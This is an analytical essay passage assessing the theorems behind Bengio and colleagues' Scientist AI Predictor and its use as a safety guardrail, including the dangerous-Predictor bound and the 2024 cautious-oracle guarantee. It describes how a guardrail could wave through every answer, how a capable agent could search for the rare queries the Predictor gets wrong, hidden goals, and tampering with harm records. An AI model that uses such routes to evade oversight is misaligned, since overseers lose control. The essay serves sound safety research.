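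One theorem concerns confident answers that the posterior does not support. With a tolerance of 0.1, an answer fails if it is above 95 percent where the posterior is below 90 percent, or below 5 percent where the posterior is above 10 percent. The share of users' queries with such failures goes to zero as training continues, assuming the Predictor converges to the posterior on nearly all of those queries. Every failure is a gap of more than 0.05 between the answer and the posterior, so if gaps that large become rare, failures do too. The theorem is correct, but a buyer would mostly want to know whether the Predictor converges in this way, which the theorem assumes.

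Another result covers observable statements whose truth the data settle. If the Predictor answers "true" or "false" when its probability is extreme enough, and "unknown" otherwise, then with enough data and computation its error rate approaches that of the ideal posterior with unlimited data. This requires that some causal model in the prior gives exactly the right probabilities, and that the data eventually reveal everything about the causal model that observations could reveal. Training must also reach the posterior. Bengio and colleagues infer that it will from the fact that only the posterior has zero loss, but training may not reach zero loss.

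They acknowledge that the data settle few interesting statements. For example, no observation proves what a politician intended. The Predictor can still be right that the posterior probability of an intention to deceive is between 60 and 70 percent, because this follows mathematically from the prior and the data. But that claim is about the posterior, so it can be true even if the politician was sincere.

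### The bound on dangerous Predictors

A Predictor that is still far from the posterior might do harm before training is finished. The main safety theorem addresses this worry. It counts a Predictor as *dangerous* if deploying it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of the specified harm by more than a chosen limit, according to the posterior. It then groups all possible Predictors into narrow bands by their loss. At every step of training,

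probability that the Predictor is dangerous ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when their parameters are random. C is the largest factor by which training can increase this share within a band. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. The proof only averages over the bands, so the theorem is only as informative as our knowledge of C and R.

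Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because they consider only harms that need many coordinated errors. In their example, the Predictor checks a mental-health chatbot's replies, and serious harm requires it to approve 100 bad replies to each of 100 users. If 1 percent of the Predictors in a band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 10^(−20,000). They note that the theorem does not assume independence and that the figure only illustrates the scale.

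But the figure holds only if the errors are independent. The same parameters produce all of a network's answers, so a network that misjudges one slow manipulation will probably misjudge others like it. If a single flaw caused all 10,000 errors, the share could be close to 1 percent.

A Predictor could have such a flaw simply by ignoring whether the software released an answer. It would then give harm the same probability either way, so the estimated increase would be zero and the guardrail would let every answer through. Training includes questions about harm, so this flaw would increase the loss, but R is the largest share in any band, including high-loss bands. Bengio and colleagues note that their argument for rarity can fail if the harmful errors coincide with kinds of error that are common in a band.

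They expect C to be small because nothing in training rewards harm. However, C compares trained Predictors with random ones that have the same loss. A random Predictor that reached a low loss by chance would probably make scattered errors, while a trained one makes systematic errors. The absence of a reward for harm does not show that systematic errors are as harmless as scattered ones. On the other hand, if R really were 10^(−20,000), the bound would still be one in a billion even if C were as large as 10^19,991.

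The paper also gives a formal version of the rule against rewarding effects. If we swap future outcomes that the prior treats as interchangeable, training must change only by the same swap. In one example, a number goes up or down by one at each step, and the Predictor's published forecasts influence the direction. A Predictor with the required symmetry cannot steer the number towards 5 from both sides, because it would have to pull equally towards −5. It could still steer the number towards 0, which stays the same when up and down are swapped. Bengio and colleagues prove that the posterior has this symmetry, but concede that it is hard to test whether a training process has it.

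A simpler result does not require C to be small. If the Predictor converges to the posterior, and the posterior is safe with the guardrail in place, the system is safe in the limit. Checking each answer separately does not establish the second condition. If a thousand answers each raise the log-odds of a disaster by just under 0.01, and the increases add up, the probability of the disaster rises from one in a million to about 2 percent.

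### The worlds in the prior

The prior gives a positive probability to every causal model, and the models can be programs of any length. Bengio and colleagues rely on this generality when they assume that at least one model is correct. But Putnam's argument applies to a class that includes every computable world. Like the Solomonoff-Levin predictor, a posterior from such a prior would learn every computable pattern, so no program can calculate it to a known accuracy for every dataset.

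The paper calls the posterior "intractable", which understates the problem by suggesting only that the calculation would take too long. For a single dataset and questions of limited length, a finite table of the right probabilities exists, but no general method can produce these tables. At best, training could produce, for every dataset, a series of estimates that approach the posterior, without anyone knowing how close they are.

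Developers could avoid this problem by restricting the prior to models that a program can list and evaluate. The guarantee would then cover fewer worlds, and the generality of programs would no longer be a reason to think that it covers the actual world.

Some forecasts also change the outcomes they predict. Suppose the Predictor estimates the chance that a bank will fail. If it publishes 5 percent, depositors stay calm and the figure is accurate, but if it publishes 90 percent, they withdraw their money and that figure is accurate too. Bengio and colleagues reply that the posterior is still well defined because it treats publishing each figure as a separate intervention. The surrounding software then chooses between self-consistent forecasts by explicit rules that people can audit, such as preferring the one with less risk of harm. A user would therefore get an accurate forecast that depends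 partly on those rules.

### What anchors "X is true"

The dataset is a list of true statements, so it is a form of positive data. Gold's obstacle takes a different form here because the prior also covers how the data were collected. In the one-falsehood example, suppose W0 and W3 are equally probable and the rest are ruled out. If records are drawn at random and one in eight would be about s3 if it were true, then after 50 records without s3, the probability that s3 is true is about 0.1 percent. If the records come from people who never mention s3, whether or not it is true, the probability is still 50 percent. How much the absence of s3 lowers its probability depends on how probable the prior makes each way of collecting the data.

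The same is true of reports. Suppose inspectors have tested every even-numbered lamp, and reports about these lamps match the tests. Nobody has tested lamp 3, but every report about it states that it works. In one causal model, reporters are reliable about all lamps, while in another they are reliable about the tested lamps but share a mistake about lamp 3. If both models predict exactly these reports, the data cannot change how probable one is relative to the other. If the first model's description is 20 bits shorter and each extra bit halves the prior probability, the first stays about a million times as probable as the second, however many such reports arrive.

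That preference may be sensible, but it comes from the prior. The choice between the two reporters in the vault example presents the same difficulty. Bengio and colleagues argue that facts are usually the simplest explanation of reports, since one fact can account for measurements, translations and claims by many unconnected people. This works for facts that people report correctly, but if people share a misconception, the misconception explains their reports just as simply.

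The Predictor might also treat "lamp 3 works" as a statement about what well-informed people would conclude, even if it is written as a factual statement. Bengio and colleagues assume that with enough data and computation, the Predictor will give such statements their intended meaning, and they suggest testing this with paraphrases, translations and contradictions. But a Predictor that imitates well-informed people would pass most of these tests, because such people are mostly consistent too. Measurements can distinguish the two meanings only in cases where well-informed people were wrong.

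An error in sorting the data could be worse than a misleading report. If the sorting step records a false claim as a fact, the posterior gives that claim a probability of 1, and no later evidence can lower it. The paper specifies what the sorting should achieve but gives no algorithm for it. Bengio and colleagues recommend checking the data and abstaining more often where errors are likely. The posterior cannot help locate those errors, because it gives everything recorded as a fact a probability of 1.

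The Scientist AI researchers say they have only partly solved the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. They argue that a hidden goal would have to appear in the explanations or produce coordinated errors, because the Explainer has to put its reasoning into words, the Predictor assigns a probability to each step, and inconsistencies increase the loss. The safety theorem is meant to make such errors improbable. According to the published summary of Bengio's talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, such a system may withhold knowledge but will not lie. The theorems support the weaker claim that, if training converges, confident answers that the posterior does not support become rare.

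### Recognising success and counting errors

A user cannot compare the Predictor with the posterior, because nobody can calculate the posterior. Consistency checks can still reveal some errors. For example, if the Predictor gives a claim a probability of 70 percent and its negation 50 percent, its answers cannot match the posterior, because the two must add up to 100 percent. Passing such checks proves little, since many wrong sets of probabilities are also consistent.

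The safety theorem is no easier to check because, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge, nobody can compute C or R directly in practice. They propose searching for dangerous Predictors within a band, which could refute the claim that R is small but could not establish it. Even a refutation would require some estimate of the posterior, because the definition of "dangerous" depends on it. Random initialisation will also almost never produce a Predictor in the low-loss bands where training is supposed to end, so developers cannot sample those bands that way.

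Bengio and colleagues say developers can compensate for finite data and computing power by using safety margins and letting the system abstain when it is uncertain. But a margin has to be at least as large as the Predictor's error, and the theory provides no way to calculate that error.

The paper also gives no bound on the number of errors. If a correct model is deterministic, the bound for the Solomonoff-Levin predictor also applies to the exact posterior, recalculated after every new fact. It does not apply to a trained Predictor, which may differ from the posterior by an unknown amount.

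The convergence assumption concerns the queries that the Predictor actually receives. The assumption is much stronger if another AI system chooses those queries, as it would when the Predictor serves as a guardrail. A capable agent that looks for actions the guardrail will allow may find the rare queries on which the Predictor is wrong.

The guarantee also does not cover deliberate misuse, uncoordinated mistakes due to too little data or computation, a prior or dataset designed to cause harm, or interactions among several Predictors. It leaves open whether a finite dataset contains enough information to identify a hazard from the posterior.

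### The earlier guarantee for a cautious oracle

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, an earlier paper from the same group, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) bound the actual probability of harm instead of the posterior's estimate of it. They imagine a committee whose members each have a theory of the world. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee averages its members' estimates of harm, the others may pull the average below the correct estimate. The most pessimistic member's estimate is always at least as high as the correct one, but a large committee may include someone who considers every action harmful.

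Their solution is to consult only theories that are plausible enough. We rank the theories by posterior probability and keep a theory if it has at least a share α of the total probability of itself and all theories above it. For example:

| Theory | Posterior probability | Share of the total so far | Estimated chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 100% | 1% |
| B | 30% | 33% | 5% |
| C | 10% | 10% | 20% |

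The average estimate is 4.1 percent. With α at 20 percent, we keep A and B and use the higher of their estimates, 5 percent. With α at 5 percent, we keep all three and use the highest estimate, 20 percent.

Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ this method never underestimates the chance of harm. The reason is that evidence from the actual world rarely counts heavily against the true theory. The probability that its posterior ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ. The data do not have to be independent, and users do not have to wait for convergence, because the guarantee holds from the first observation onwards. (The paper also proves a version for independent data that has no α, but it holds only after some unknown number of observations.)

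This guarantee makes the guardrail cautious. In an experiment, an agent repeatedly chose one of ten actions to collect rewards, but a reward above a certain threshold caused an explosion that ended the episode. There were 1,024 equally probable theories about the rewards, so a 99 percent guarantee requires α to be below about one in 100,000. With α near zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action. With α near 1, it rarely intervened and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the average. In a realistic class of theories, the true one might have a prior probability far below 1 in 1,024, and nobody would know how far below.

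The 2024 paper also examines the difference between harm that occurs and harm that a system records. As long as the recording works, the data cannot distinguish a theory about harm from a theory about recorded harm. If the recording fails, the data wrongly favour the theory about recorded harm. But if α is small enough, both theories very probably stay on the list until then. A cautious agent could therefore avoid the first act of tampering with the records, provided that the true theory counts tampering as harmful.

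The two guarantees do not combine into one that covers a real system. The 2024 theorem limits actual harm only if the posterior probabilities are exact and the prior includes the true theory. The 2026 theorem allows for an imperfect Predictor, but measures danger by the posterior. The newer guardrail also uses a single probability of harm from the Predictor, which approximates an average over theories. If the true theory has a posterior probability of 1 percent and predicts certain disaster, it adds only one percentage point to that average.

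### Evidence so far

The case for the Predictor is still almost entirely theoretical. In late November 2026, LawZero's research list included no experiment with a trained Predictor. LawZero (2026) announced in July that the chip maker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components at scale, and Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. Published criticism seems to concern earlier versions of the proposal. For example, *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects that the proposal does not fully address the consequences of success.

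Researchers could run an informative experiment without building the whole system. Bengio and colleagues suggest further training an existing language model on sorted data with their objective. Researchers could choose known errors that most sources repeat, leave the measurements that revealed them out of the training data, and then ask the trained model about them. If the model gave an error a high probability as a factual statement, this would be evidence that separating reports from facts is not enough to recover the truth. A good result would be encouraging, but only about errors that people have already discovered.
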